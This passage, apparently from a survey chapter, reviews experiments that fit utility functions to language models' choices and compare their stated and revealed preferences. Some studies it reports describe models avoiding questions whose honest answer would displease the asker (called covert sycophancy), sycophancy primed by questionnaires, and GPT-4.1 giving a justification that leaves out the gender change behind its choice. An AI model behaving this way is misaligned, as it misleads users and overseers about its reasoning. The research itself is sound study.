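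The Kantian utility predicts higher prices, but the Kantian models charged less than the self-interested ones under both prompts, and less than the competitive price under one. A firm with this utility gives half its weight to what it would earn if its rival charged the same price, and two firms together earn 67.5 at the monopoly price, compared with 44.6 at the competitive price. Two firms that maximise this utility in a single round should charge about 1.71, well above the competitive price. Lu and colleagues consider low prices consistent with a preference for rules that everyone could follow. That would make sense if the rule had to be good for customers too, but the training utility counted only the player's own payoff.

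## Experiments on whether language models choose consistently

Lu and colleagues knew which utility function they had trained into their models. Most language models have no known utility function, because developers train them to predict text and then to give answers that people approve of, and neither step specifies a ranking of outcomes. Researchers therefore give the models choices and check whether any utility function fits the answers.

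### Budgets for GPT-3.5

For *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, economists told GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to act as a human decision maker and divide a budget of 100 points between two goods. The pairs of goods were two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for itself and money for another person; and meat and tomatoes. For each pair, the economists made 100 runs of 25 purchases at randomly drawn prices. They also recruited 347 Americans, some of whom faced the same budgets.

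Between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs satisfied GARP, depending on the goods. The table gives the average CCEI, with two variations discussed below.

| Goods | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, list of 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for self or another | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
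| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

A model that always split its points evenly would also have a CCEI of 1, but GPT-3.5 responded to prices more strongly than such a model would. The utility function fitted to its food choices implies that it spends about two thirds of its points on meat when tomatoes cost twice as much as meat.

Andrews points out that the experiment used only two goods and relatively few budgets. He accepts that the test had enough power for its purpose, since nearly all random choosers failed it, but thinks richer settings would be more demanding. Crawford and Tian showed that extra goods alone would not make the test harder. A stronger reason to add a third good is that with only two, any cycle among three or more bundles includes a contradiction between two of them. The experiment therefore could not test whether purchases that are consistent in pairs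 are also consistent in longer chains.

The variations in the last two columns are a bigger problem for forecasting. The economists first stated prices as "1 point = X units" and then as "Y points = 1 unit". A price of "1 point = 0.5 units" is the same as "2 points = 1 unit", so the available bundles did not change. Yet the average CCEI fell for all four pairs of goods. The model also responded less to prices. For food, the rank correlation between relative price and relative quantity weakened from −0.99 to −0.50. For money shared with another person, it went from −0.95 to 0.27, so the model tended to buy relatively more of whatever had become more expensive. A utility function fitted under one wording would have predicted purchases under the other poorly.

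The model also chose less consistently when it had to pick one of 11 bundles from a list instead of naming its own. People's consistency fell in both variations too, but not as much.

The paper suggests that GPT-3.5 falls back on phrases that are common in its training text, such as "50-50 split", when a task is unfamiliar. This can't fully explain its inconsistent choices, because a model that always split its points evenly would satisfy GARP. Even splits could lead to inconsistency only if the model used them on some budgets and not on others.

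### A utility for each of 500 outcomes

Budget experiments cover a few goods that come in quantities. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether models also rank very different states of the world. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed these in pairs to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They describe this as mainly a stated-preference method, since the model doesn't receive what it chooses.

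They asked about each pair in both orders and sampled several answers, which gave a probability for each pair. To these probabilities they fitted a Thurstonian model, named after Thurstone's forerunner of the logit. It treats the utility of an outcome x as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The probability that the language model prefers x to y is then

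P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

Suppose the fit gives the parrot a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and gives property rights for AIs a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The difference in means is 0.6, and the square root of 0.36 + 0.64 is 1, so the language model should choose the parrot with probability Φ(0.6), or 0.73. If the parrot's standard deviation were 2.4, the probability would be 0.59. The ordinary logit has one choice precision for all options, while the Thurstonian model allows the language model's choices to be more erratic for some outcomes than for others.

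An analyst can use the fitted utilities to predict comparisons left out of the fitting. There are 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes, but the Thurstonian model has only 1,000 parameters, so it can't store every answer. It also can't reproduce a cycle, because it always favours the outcome with the higher mean. If a language model's choices were full of cycles, the predictions would often fail. Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on held-out comparisons and found that they represent larger models' preferences better. However, every outcome in such a test has already appeared in other pairs. The fit can't predict choices involving a 501st outcome, because that outcome's mean and standard deviation are unknown.

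Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles by sampling sets of three outcomes. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sets formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a coin decided each choice. Larger models also chose the same outcome more consistently when the question was repeated or the order of the options changed. The researchers interpret both findings as evidence that coherent preferences emerge as models grow.

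Part of the trend in decisiveness could be due to differences in position bias. A model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome half the time across both orders, so the method records it as indifferent. If larger models have less of this bias, they will look more decisive even if their ranking of outcomes is no firmer.

### More of what made an outcome attractive

A utility fitted to 500 separate outcomes does not use the meaning of their descriptions. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the models' choices are consistent with those meanings. If a model prefers A to B, and A+ has more of whatever makes A desirable, the model should normally prefer A+ to B as well. If it prefers A+ to A and B to A+, but still prefers A to B, its preferences form a cycle.

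Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, with the original in the middle. For instance, a ladder about wildlife might run from saving very few species to saving very many. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people revised some of them, and GPT-5.5 checked that each step was an improvement. This left 100 ladders. They then had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each.

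When models compared two versions of the same outcome, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Models also compared each of the seven versions, from worst to best, with one of the 30 other outcomes. The rate at which a model chose the version should have risen or stayed the same at each step, but it often fell at least once. Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of these sequences had no fall.

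The table shows this percentage for some of the models, with and without reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model did best in its family, which is evidence against a simple relation between size and coherence. Ajayi and colleagues note that developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, so comparisons by size are hard to interpret. All three GPT-5.4 models did better with reasoning, but GLM-4.5 did worse.

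The measure counts a single small dip as a failure but a flat sequence as a success. A model that always answered "A" would therefore get a perfect score, because it would choose the ladder outcome exactly half the time at every step. Opus 4.6's choice rates were notably flat across the ladder, so some of its high score may come from ignoring differences between the versions when it compares them with other outcomes.

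Despite these failures, the choices were quite predictable. For each ladder, Ajayi and colleagues fitted a logit to 80% of the comparisons, using only the step on the ladder and the identity of the other outcome, and then forecast the remaining 20%. They scored the forecasts by the probability that a random trial in which the model chose the ladder outcome had a higher forecast than a random trial in which it did not. This averaged 91.8%, against 66.4% when they shuffled the steps. GLM-4.5 Base, which had not been trained to act as an assistant, reached 79.4% even though only 10.1% of its sequences had no fall.

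In these experiments, a simple preference model predicts most choices even though many sequences of choices violate the ordering, because an agent that usually prefers more of a good thing is predictable even if it makes exceptions. In the steel and aluminium example, the purchases were consistent but the next one was still uncertain.

### A choice made in one token

Both of these experiments infer utilities from answers. With some language models, an analyst can instead read the numbers that generate the answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) does this for choices between investment portfolios.

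A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then draws the next token with probability proportional to exp(score / τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the output is. If the model has to answer with the single token "A" or "B", this is exactly the logit choice model, with the score as the utility of each answer and 1/τ as the choice precision. For example, if A scores 3 and B scores 2, the model picks A with probability 0.73 at a temperature of 1 and 0.88 at a temperature of 0.5.

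McFadden had to infer utilities from choices and assume a distribution for the random term. Buchanan and Foster could directly read the scores of seven models with public weights, and the random term is the sampling procedure. For five proprietary models, they estimated probabilities mostly from repeated answers.

The formula holds for any scores, including those of an untrained network, so it does not show that a model has preferences. Within one prompt, the scores always rank the answers without cycles. A stable preference also requires the scores to be consistent across prompts. The formula does not describe a model that reasons before answering, because the model's overall chance of answering "A" is an average over all the reasoning it might have written, and an average of logit probabilities does not generally follow the logit formula. Buchanan and Foster tested only models answering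 without reasoning.

They described each portfolio by its expected return and the standard deviation of that return, and ran six checks:

- Completeness: the model puts its probability on the listed labels and not on other tokens.
- Reflexivity: two labels for the same portfolio are equally likely.
- Monotonicity: a portfolio with a higher return and less risk is the likelier choice.
- Transitivity: choices from separate pairs of portfolios don't form a cycle.
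- Continuity: as a portfolio changes gradually from worse than another to better, the model passes through indifference.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: adding a third portfolio that is worse than both others leaves the odds between those two unchanged.

All twelve models passed the monotonicity and continuity checks perfectly. The table gives the other scores for five of them, where 1 is best.

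| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |

The models handled returns and risks sensibly but reacted to features of the menu that should not matter. GPT-4o's reflexivity score means that when both options were the same portfolio, it gave one label a probability of 99.5% on average. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless because the investor gets the same portfolio either way. But they also find the bias among nearly identical options, where it would determine which one the investor gets.

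For a single comparison, an independence score of 0.301 means that adding the useless third portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of 5.6. A change of that size hardly affects the choice if the odds were 1,000 to 1, but it can turn odds of 2 to 1 into nearly 3 to 1 the other way. The models' ranking is therefore much more stable than the strength of their preferences, and a forecaster will mostly notice the instability in close decisions.

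The high transitivity scores also depend on a correction. Buchanan and Foster showed each menu in both orders and averaged the results to cancel any constant advantage of the label "A". They therefore measured how consistently a model chooses without its position bias, whereas a user who asks only once gets an answer that hasn't been corrected for it.

### From scores to a portfolio

Buchanan and Foster next estimated each model's attitude to risk, using the utility function

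V = μ − r × (σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return and σ its standard deviation, both in per cent, and r measures risk aversion. All twelve models had a positive r, ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B).

One portfolio has a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 25%. Qwen's utilities for them are 7.5 and 9.6, so it should prefer the riskier portfolio. Ministral's are 6.1 and 3.2, so it should prefer the safer one. The choice probabilities also depend on each model's choice precision, which at a temperature of 1 was 0.311 for Qwen and 0.098 for Ministral. Qwen should choose the riskier portfolio with probability 0.66 and Ministral with probability 0.43. Ministral's probability is close to 0.5 despite its much stronger risk aversion because its choice precision is low.

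This utility function accounted for about 89% of the variation in the corrected score differences for Qwen and 90% for Ministral. It fitted some proprietary models less well. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, for example, scored only 0.425 on a similar measure based on sampled choices.

### The same trade-off in another form

A fitted utility is most useful for forecasting if it still holds when the same choice is described differently. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested this with games in which a model divides money between itself and another player. Most models favoured equal splits, and the fitted parameters implied a stronger dislike of inequality than people show in similar experiments. But masking the social context moved the models towards maximising their own payoff.

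Whether this is inconsistent depends on how the outcomes are described, as with Thoma's coffee and tea. A model that cares about fairness has no reason to split money evenly if nothing in the prompt suggests that another person gets the rest. The payoffs alone don't determine the choice, so a forecaster can't rely only on them. Cook and colleagues also tested models on a job-search task, in which the models had to accept a wage offer or wait for another. Some responses to this task fitted no consistent preferences.

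Willingness to pay allows a sharper test, because money provides a common scale. It can be estimated by fitting a logit to choices. If a harbour view raises a hotel room's fitted utility by 0.6 and each extra $10 lowers it by 0.2, the view is worth $30. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), models chose between 240 pairs of hotel rooms on a user's behalf. The estimates were meaningful for Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though generally higher than those for human guests in an earlier study. They rose when the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying and fell when it described a student on a budget, as they should for a good travel assistant.

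The method failed for four smaller models. They tended to pick the first room regardless of what it offered, and the fitted logit implied that they preferred higher prices. Reusens and colleagues left these models out of the main analysis, so the study's results don't show that language models in general have a usable willingness to pay.

An analyst can also ask a model for an amount of money instead of a choice. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether two ways of asking for an amount give consistent answers. They gave six models a description of a person's tastes. One kind of question asked for the most that this person would pay for an item. The other showed two items with prices and asked how much to add to or take off one price to make the person indifferent between them.

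Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $400 for a flight that costs $220, and at most $500 for another that costs $360. The traveller would then gain $180 from the cheaper flight and $140 from the more expensive one. If the model is also asked what price change would make the two flights equally good for the traveller, it should answer that the more expensive flight has to become $40 cheaper. If it answers instead that this flight could cost $20 more, it is inconsistent, because its estimates favour the cheaper flight and its comparison favours the more expensive one.

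Ford and colleagues asked 300 such questions about flights, apartments and hotel rooms, 15 times each, and compared the average answers, so random variation between answers doesn't explain the results. They assumed only that the benefit of an offer is the item's value minus its price, and let each item have any value. They tested each of nine combinations of domain and description of the person separately. Five of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed all nine tests, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed four.

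Even the best-fitting values differed from the average answers by 2 to 6% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45% for hotels. When Ford and colleagues compared the two ways of asking about the same pair, the answers differed by more than chance in 42 to 88% of cases, depending on the model. Most of these differences would not have changed a decision. The two answers clearly favoured opposite offers in 2 to 13% of cases.

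These answers concern an imagined customer, so they show that the model judges the customer's preferences inconsistently, which may not extend to choices it makes for itself. Ford and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison. The wording of a question is known to affect what people say they would pay, so people might have failed the same tests.

### How much to read into a fitted utility

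Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense", that these systems do more than repeat biases in the training data, and that they could guide what the models do. They also report that models represent the utilities internally. If they are right, a fitted utility describes something lasting about the model, and a forecaster could expect it to help predict the model's behaviour outside the questionnaire.

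Andrews interprets such experiments more cautiously. He describes most of this work as diagnostic, meaning that it documents whether a system has particular consistency properties, and notes that many utility functions can rationalise the same finite set of choices. Ajayi and colleagues object that a utility function fitted to a fixed set of choices is weak evidence of values unless it generalises to new cases.

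The held-out comparisons in *Utility Engineering* answer part of this objection, because a utility function that merely redescribed the fitted choices would not predict others. They show that a single ranking captures a model's choices between known outcomes well when the questions use one format and the answers are averaged over both orders. Whether the same ranking would hold in another format remains untested by these comparisons. Rewording the prices changed GPT-3.5's behaviour even though the available bundles stayed the same, and newer models gave Ford and colleagues incompatible values for the same flights and hotel rooms.

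A defender of the stronger view could reply that a language model can play many roles, each of which may have its own stable preferences. Andrews therefore recommends checking consistency within one role, and cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving a model the persona of a specialist, such as a biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. But Ford and colleagues kept the description of the customer fixed and changed only the form of the question, so different roles do not obviously explain their results.

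When choices depend on the format, a forecaster can still predict them by modelling the format too. If a language model favours the first option, the forecaster can add a constant to that option's utility and estimate it along with the language model's attitude to risk. The constant improves the forecast for a given menu, although it would be odd to say that the language model values an option for being listed first.

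## Experiments on what language models say they prefer and what they choose

Besides rewording a question, researchers can give a model options to choose between instead of asking what it prefers in general.

A language model's stated preference is usually its answer to a general question, such as whether honesty matters more than kindness, or how much worse a missed diagnosis is than a false alarm. Researchers infer its revealed preferences from its choices. Nottingham's *lit review stated vs revealed preferences* lists three ways to collect those choices: put the model in a game, study logs of real conversations, or write realistic scenarios and see how the model acts. Developers hold most of the logs, so outside researchers mainly use games and scenarios.

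Researchers disagree about when a choice in a scenario counts as a revealed preference. Buchanan and Foster treat one-token answers about invented portfolios as revealed-preference data, and Cook and colleagues describe the choices in their allocation games as revealed preferences. Mazeika and colleagues also use hypothetical choices, but call their method mainly a stated-preference one.

### A general principle and a particular case

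Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared models' general principles with their choices in particular cases. They wrote 23 general questions about morality, risk, fairness, reciprocity and a few other matters. Each question sets one principle against another, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They worded each question in ten ways and used the share of answers that favoured a principle as the probability that the model would state a preference for it.

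They then described several concrete cases for each question. In one, the model controls a self-driving car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves and hits one other person. In a variant, swerving would hit two people. The share of cases in which the model chose the action that fits the principle gave a second probability, and the gap is the difference between the two:

D = |P(principle, in the cases) − P(principle, in the general question)|

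If a model endorses the sacrifice in all ten wordings but swerves in only 60% of the cases, D is 0.4. Over the 23 questions, D averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it varied widely, ranging from 0.06 to 1 for GPT-4.1. Gu and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but left it out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions.

They report a second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averaged 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini. They interpret the higher figure as a deeper change in GPT-4.1's internal reasoning. But both measures use the same answer frequencies, and the divergence is more sensitive when the general answers were nearly unanimous. A fall in an answer's frequency from 0.9 to 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.51, while a fall from 0.7 to 0.3 gives 0.34, although D is 0.4 both times.

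A model can have a large D even if its preferences stay the same. GPT-4.1 endorsed sacrificing one life to save five and swerved to hit one person, but refused to swerve when that meant hitting two. Gu and colleagues count the refusal as a deviation from the principle. Yet an agent that considers killing someone three times as bad as letting someone die would give all three answers. Such an agent would be easy to predict. For example, it would swerve into two people to save seven.

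Some of the cases also don't test the preference stated in the general question. For example, GPT-4.1 agreed that employees should be paid by contribution. The matching cases describe someone who contributes 5% less than others but insists on equal bonuses, and the model has to pick the reason. It picked greed when the person was a colleague and the difficulty of measuring performance when the person was "you". This is self-serving, but neither answer shows how GPT-4.1 would divide the bonuses.

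In a dating scenario used by Gu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 chose a very attractive partner over a richer one when playing a man called Peter, but chose the richer partner when playing Kate, a woman with the same looks and income. When the researchers asked it to justify the second choice, its answer referred to compatibility and did not mention gender, the only thing that had changed. Anyone who used that explanation to predict further choices would have left out gender, even though changing it had changed the model's choice.

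### Whether the model has to live with its choice

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that Gu and colleagues did not measure revealed preferences. The cases were hypothetical, and the models had no reason to think they were facing the choices. The prompt about the self-driving car even asks what the car *should* do. If a stated preference is a preference the agent reports without having to act on it, the objection is correct, and the gap Gu and colleagues found is between two kinds of stated preference. The finding is still informative, because people who write principles for a model may expect its answers about cases to follow from those principles.

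It is standard practice in economics to give participants in an experiment what they choose, so that they have a reason to choose truthfully. Wang and colleagues follow this practice by making language models do the task they pick. It is unclear whether this gives a model a similar reason, since nobody knows whether it minds extra work. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose and take no position on whether the models have experiences.

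In forecasting, how closely a test resembles the behaviour of interest matters more than what the test is called. An agent that picks a task and starts on it in a test is doing much the same as an agent at work deciding what to do next. Answers to hypothetical questions are good evidence for forecasting answers to other hypothetical questions. *Utility Engineering* tested such forecasts on held-out comparisons, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average.

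### Letting a model decline to choose

Gu and colleagues left Claude out of their comparison because it gave neutral answers. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) examines how such answers affect the measured gap between what models say they prefer and what they choose, across 24 models. It uses a framework by Chiu and colleagues, whose 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, come from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published.

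Mahajan and colleagues got a stated ranking by asking each model, for every pair of values, which should take priority. They got the revealed ranking from 3,000 dilemmas in which the model plays an AI system with two possible actions. In one kind of dilemma, reporting a lie supports truthfulness, while letting the lie continue protects someone's life. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

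When models had to pick a side in both the general questions and the dilemmas, the correlation varied greatly between models and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. Mahajan and colleagues then let the models answer the general questions with "equal" or "it depends" and ranked the values using only the remaining answers, while the dilemmas still required a choice. The correlation rose markedly across models, to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, it fell to around zero or below for many of them.

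Forced choice explains the first change. A model that is indifferent between privacy and creativity still has to pick one, so an answer that depends on incidental details of the wording counts as much as one that reflects a firm preference. Neutral options remove many of these wording-dependent answers from the ranking.

Neutral answers can also leave very little data. Mahajan and colleagues asked each model 1,200 general questions (240 ordered pairs in five wordings), and between 48% and 100% of a model's answers were neutral. If 95% were neutral, 60 answers would be left, about seven or eight comparisons for each value. Many models were just as reluctant in the dilemmas, and some small Mistral models declined to choose in almost all of them. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't show that these models act against their stated values, because the few remaining choices hardly determine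 a ranking.

Which version a forecaster should use depends on what the agent will be able to do. A purchasing agent has to order or wait, and waiting has consequences too, so a forced choice is closer to its actual situation. If the agent can pass a decision to a manager, its neutral answers help predict how often it will do so, and dropping them loses information the forecast needs. Mahajan and colleagues likewise recommend including neutrality in the model of the agent's preferences.

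The choice of method also affects whether capability appears related to the agreement between stated and revealed preferences. When neutral answers were allowed only in the general questions, the two rankings tended to be more similar in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models. The other two versions showed no clear relation.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to bring the models' forced choices into line with their stated rankings by putting each model's ranking in its instructions and telling it always to follow the higher-ranked value. This helped a few models, but many, including the Claude models, became less consistent with their rankings. A stated ranking therefore did not reliably predict a model's forced choices, even when the model was told to follow it.

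### Choosing a task and then starting it

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each trial, the model read two options, wrote its choice on the first line and went straight on to the work. There were three designs:

- The model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, with the longer one exactly twice the length. Three tasks were tedious: converting temperatures, writing Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically. Three were creative: writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke meanings for acronyms.
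- The model chose which of two questions to answer. The set contained 180 real questions from the website Quora and 20 synthetic ones.
- The model chose between two work tasks from GDPval, a set of tasks that OpenAI compiled from 44 occupations. To save money, Wang and colleagues cut the work off after 300 tokens, but the models didn't know this when they chose.

For the questions and work tasks, they fitted a Bradley–Terry model (the logit for choices between two options), which gives each option a score, and added a constant for position bias. Wang and colleagues report scores in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

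The position biases were often larger than the differences between tasks. Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever work task came first by 964 points, or odds of 257 to 1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second by 639. A model that prefers one task to another by 200 points and favours the first position by 400 would pick the preferred task with probability 0.97 when it comes first and 0.24 when it comes second. The fit separates the two effects, so the scores describe the model's ranking of the tasks, but forecasting a particular choice also requires the position bias.

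The models were usually more likely to pick the shorter version when the task was tedious than when it was creative, even when both tasks called for the same length of output. A general dislike of long answers would not produce this difference. The difference was larger in more capable models, as measured by an index of benchmark results. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that don't, though the second figure could be due to chance.

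Nearly every model liked the synthetic questions best. To make them, Wang and colleagues let the models write about anything they liked, then had a language model compose questions that would call for such texts. Most of these questions were invitations to reflect on abstract topics. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting ranked next, while all 20 models disliked recommending products and making ethical judgements. A model's favourite kind of question typically scored over 600 points higher than its least favourite, which means that the model would choose the favourite 97% of the time when offered both.

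Wang and colleagues also estimated the effects of 15 features on a larger set of 514 questions. The models avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not want to hear. A high rating on this feature lowered a question's score by 310 points, enough to reduce an even chance of selection to about 14%. A high risk of harm lowered the score by only 120 points, and explicit obscenity lowered it by 463. Wang and colleagues call this avoidance covert sycophancy, because the model spares the asker's feelings by not answering rather than by flattering them. They concede that something else about these questions could be responsible. The models also rated the questions on these features themselves, and their ratings agreed only moderately.

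The models had similar preferences. The median rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.79 for the ten categories of question, but 0.53 for the nine industries in the work tasks and 0.46 for individual work tasks. Most models ranked professional, scientific and technical work high and real estate low.

### Cycles and position bias

More capable models had fewer cycles among the Quora questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. Mazeika and colleagues had found the same trend in stated preferences.

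Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the options and counted cycles in the raw choices, so position bias inflates the cycle rate. A model that always takes the first option would have as many cycles as one that chooses at random. Reasoning models had much less position bias than the others. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with the strongest biases, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for the questions and −0.25 for the work tasks, and the second figure could easily be due to chance.

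They consider the full results more representative, since preferences that depend on position are incoherent whatever the cause. A forecaster has reason to separate the causes, because a constant term in the model can capture position bias, but no single ranking can reproduce a cycle.

### Which of these results are forecasts

Wang and colleagues fitted the Bradley–Terry scores to choices they had already observed and report no test on held-out choices, so the fit's predictive accuracy is unknown. The 200 questions form 20 groups, each with one question from each of ten categories, and models compared questions only within a group. A test on held-out choices could therefore cover only comparisons within a group, and the data do not show whether a model prefers a question in one group to a question in another. The fitting procedure puts the groups on a common scale by pulling all scores towards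 zero, which in effect assumes that the groups are equally attractive on average.

Two of their results come closer to prediction. The agreement between models suggests that one model's ranking of question categories is a reasonable first guess at another's. What the models wrote when they could write anything also indicated which questions they would choose, although the synthetic questions may have differed from the human ones in other ways.

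The models' agreement in free writing, where 84% of all the essays were contemplative, did not extend to free time with tools. Given a terminal and web access, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical pictures such as Mandelbrot sets, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

### When a model's self-report predicts its behaviour

A questionnaire takes much less work to run than a set of behavioural tests, so it would be useful if a model's description of itself predicted what it does. Earlier studies mostly found that it doesn't, but they relied on the Big Five, a set of broad personality traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness. These traits also predict specific behaviour poorly in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20.

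In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the Big Five with questions about one behaviour in one setting, based on the theory of planned behaviour. For example, they might ask a model whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, rather than whether it is cautious, as a Big Five questionnaire might. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

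They tested 11 models on four tasks: a card game that measures risk-taking, a test of whether the model yields to social pressure, a two-stage test of how honestly it reports its confidence, and a word-association test of implicit bias. They ran each model about 54 times per task, varying the temperature, the random seed, the system prompt and the policy that the questionnaire described, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. The correlations show whether runs with a stronger stated intention or attitude also had more of the matching behaviour. The questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation for half of the comparisons and in separate conversations for the other half.

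| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one conversation and the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The Big Five predicted nothing in either arrangement. The specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do with people, provided the model could still see its answers. For sycophancy, the relation vanished in a fresh conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute this to priming, in which a model that has just evaluated a policy tends to adopt it without being asked. The questionnaire was influencing the behaviour it was supposed to predict, and a developer who gives a model a questionnaire before release can't count on that influence in new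 conversations after deployment.

The honesty result held up better, perhaps because training fixes more of that behaviour in advance. The implicit-bias result was stable but reversed, with the model producing more stereotyped associations in runs where it professed a stronger intention to be unbiased. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this from research on people. A forecaster could use this relation by reversing its sign, but the model's earlier behaviour is a better predictor, since it predicts later behaviour almost perfectly (last column).

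The models behind these averages also differed widely. When Kocielnik and colleagues pooled the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive relation across separate conversations. For Qwen 235B, the relation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models detailed personas made their self-reports more varied and usually more consistent between conversations, but did not restore the relation in any of the nine models that lacked it.

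These correlations are better evidence of predictive value than Wang and colleagues' scores, because nobody fitted the self-reports to the behaviour. But a correlation within one model can only suggest which of its runs will be more sycophantic, not how sycophantic the model will be.

### Forecasting people from their choices and their instructions

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two kinds of evidence directly by having a language model predict people's choices. Their 267 participants each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They then made 13 new choices themselves. Since the agent's choices could determine their bonus, participants had a reason to write good instructions.

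Claude Opus 4.5 forecast the new choices from either the earlier choices or the written instructions. Ellis and Huang also fitted each person's earlier choices with a standard utility model that had one parameter for risk aversion and a logit for errors.

| Basis of the forecast | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
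| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Utility model fitted to those choices | 75% |

Instructions raised accuracy 6 points above the 65% baseline, and past choices raised it 9 points. Given the same choices, the simple utility model did about as well as Claude, and the difference between them could be due to chance. Two informative past choices were enough to match the written instructions, but two easy choices, in which one lottery was plainly better, raised accuracy only to 68%.

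Written instructions can convey nearly as much as choices, as Claude's version shows, but people find them hard to write. Theirs averaged 239 characters and Claude's 1,546. The difficulty was greatest for people whose choices departed from expected utility theory. One such departure is to prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so the theory implies that the preference should stay the same. Each such reversal in a person's first 13 choices was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points for forecasts from instructions and 2.6 points for forecasts from choices.

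Choices worked better than instructions on average, but instructions worked better for 28% of participants. When participants were asked which of the two agents should act for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than guessing.

Both forecasts were about further lottery choices, so the experiment tested held-out prediction, not transfer. The stated preferences were general instructions, comparable to the principles in Gu and colleagues' base questions. Nobody in the experiment made hypothetical choices, so the result doesn't show that real choices predict better than hypothetical ones.

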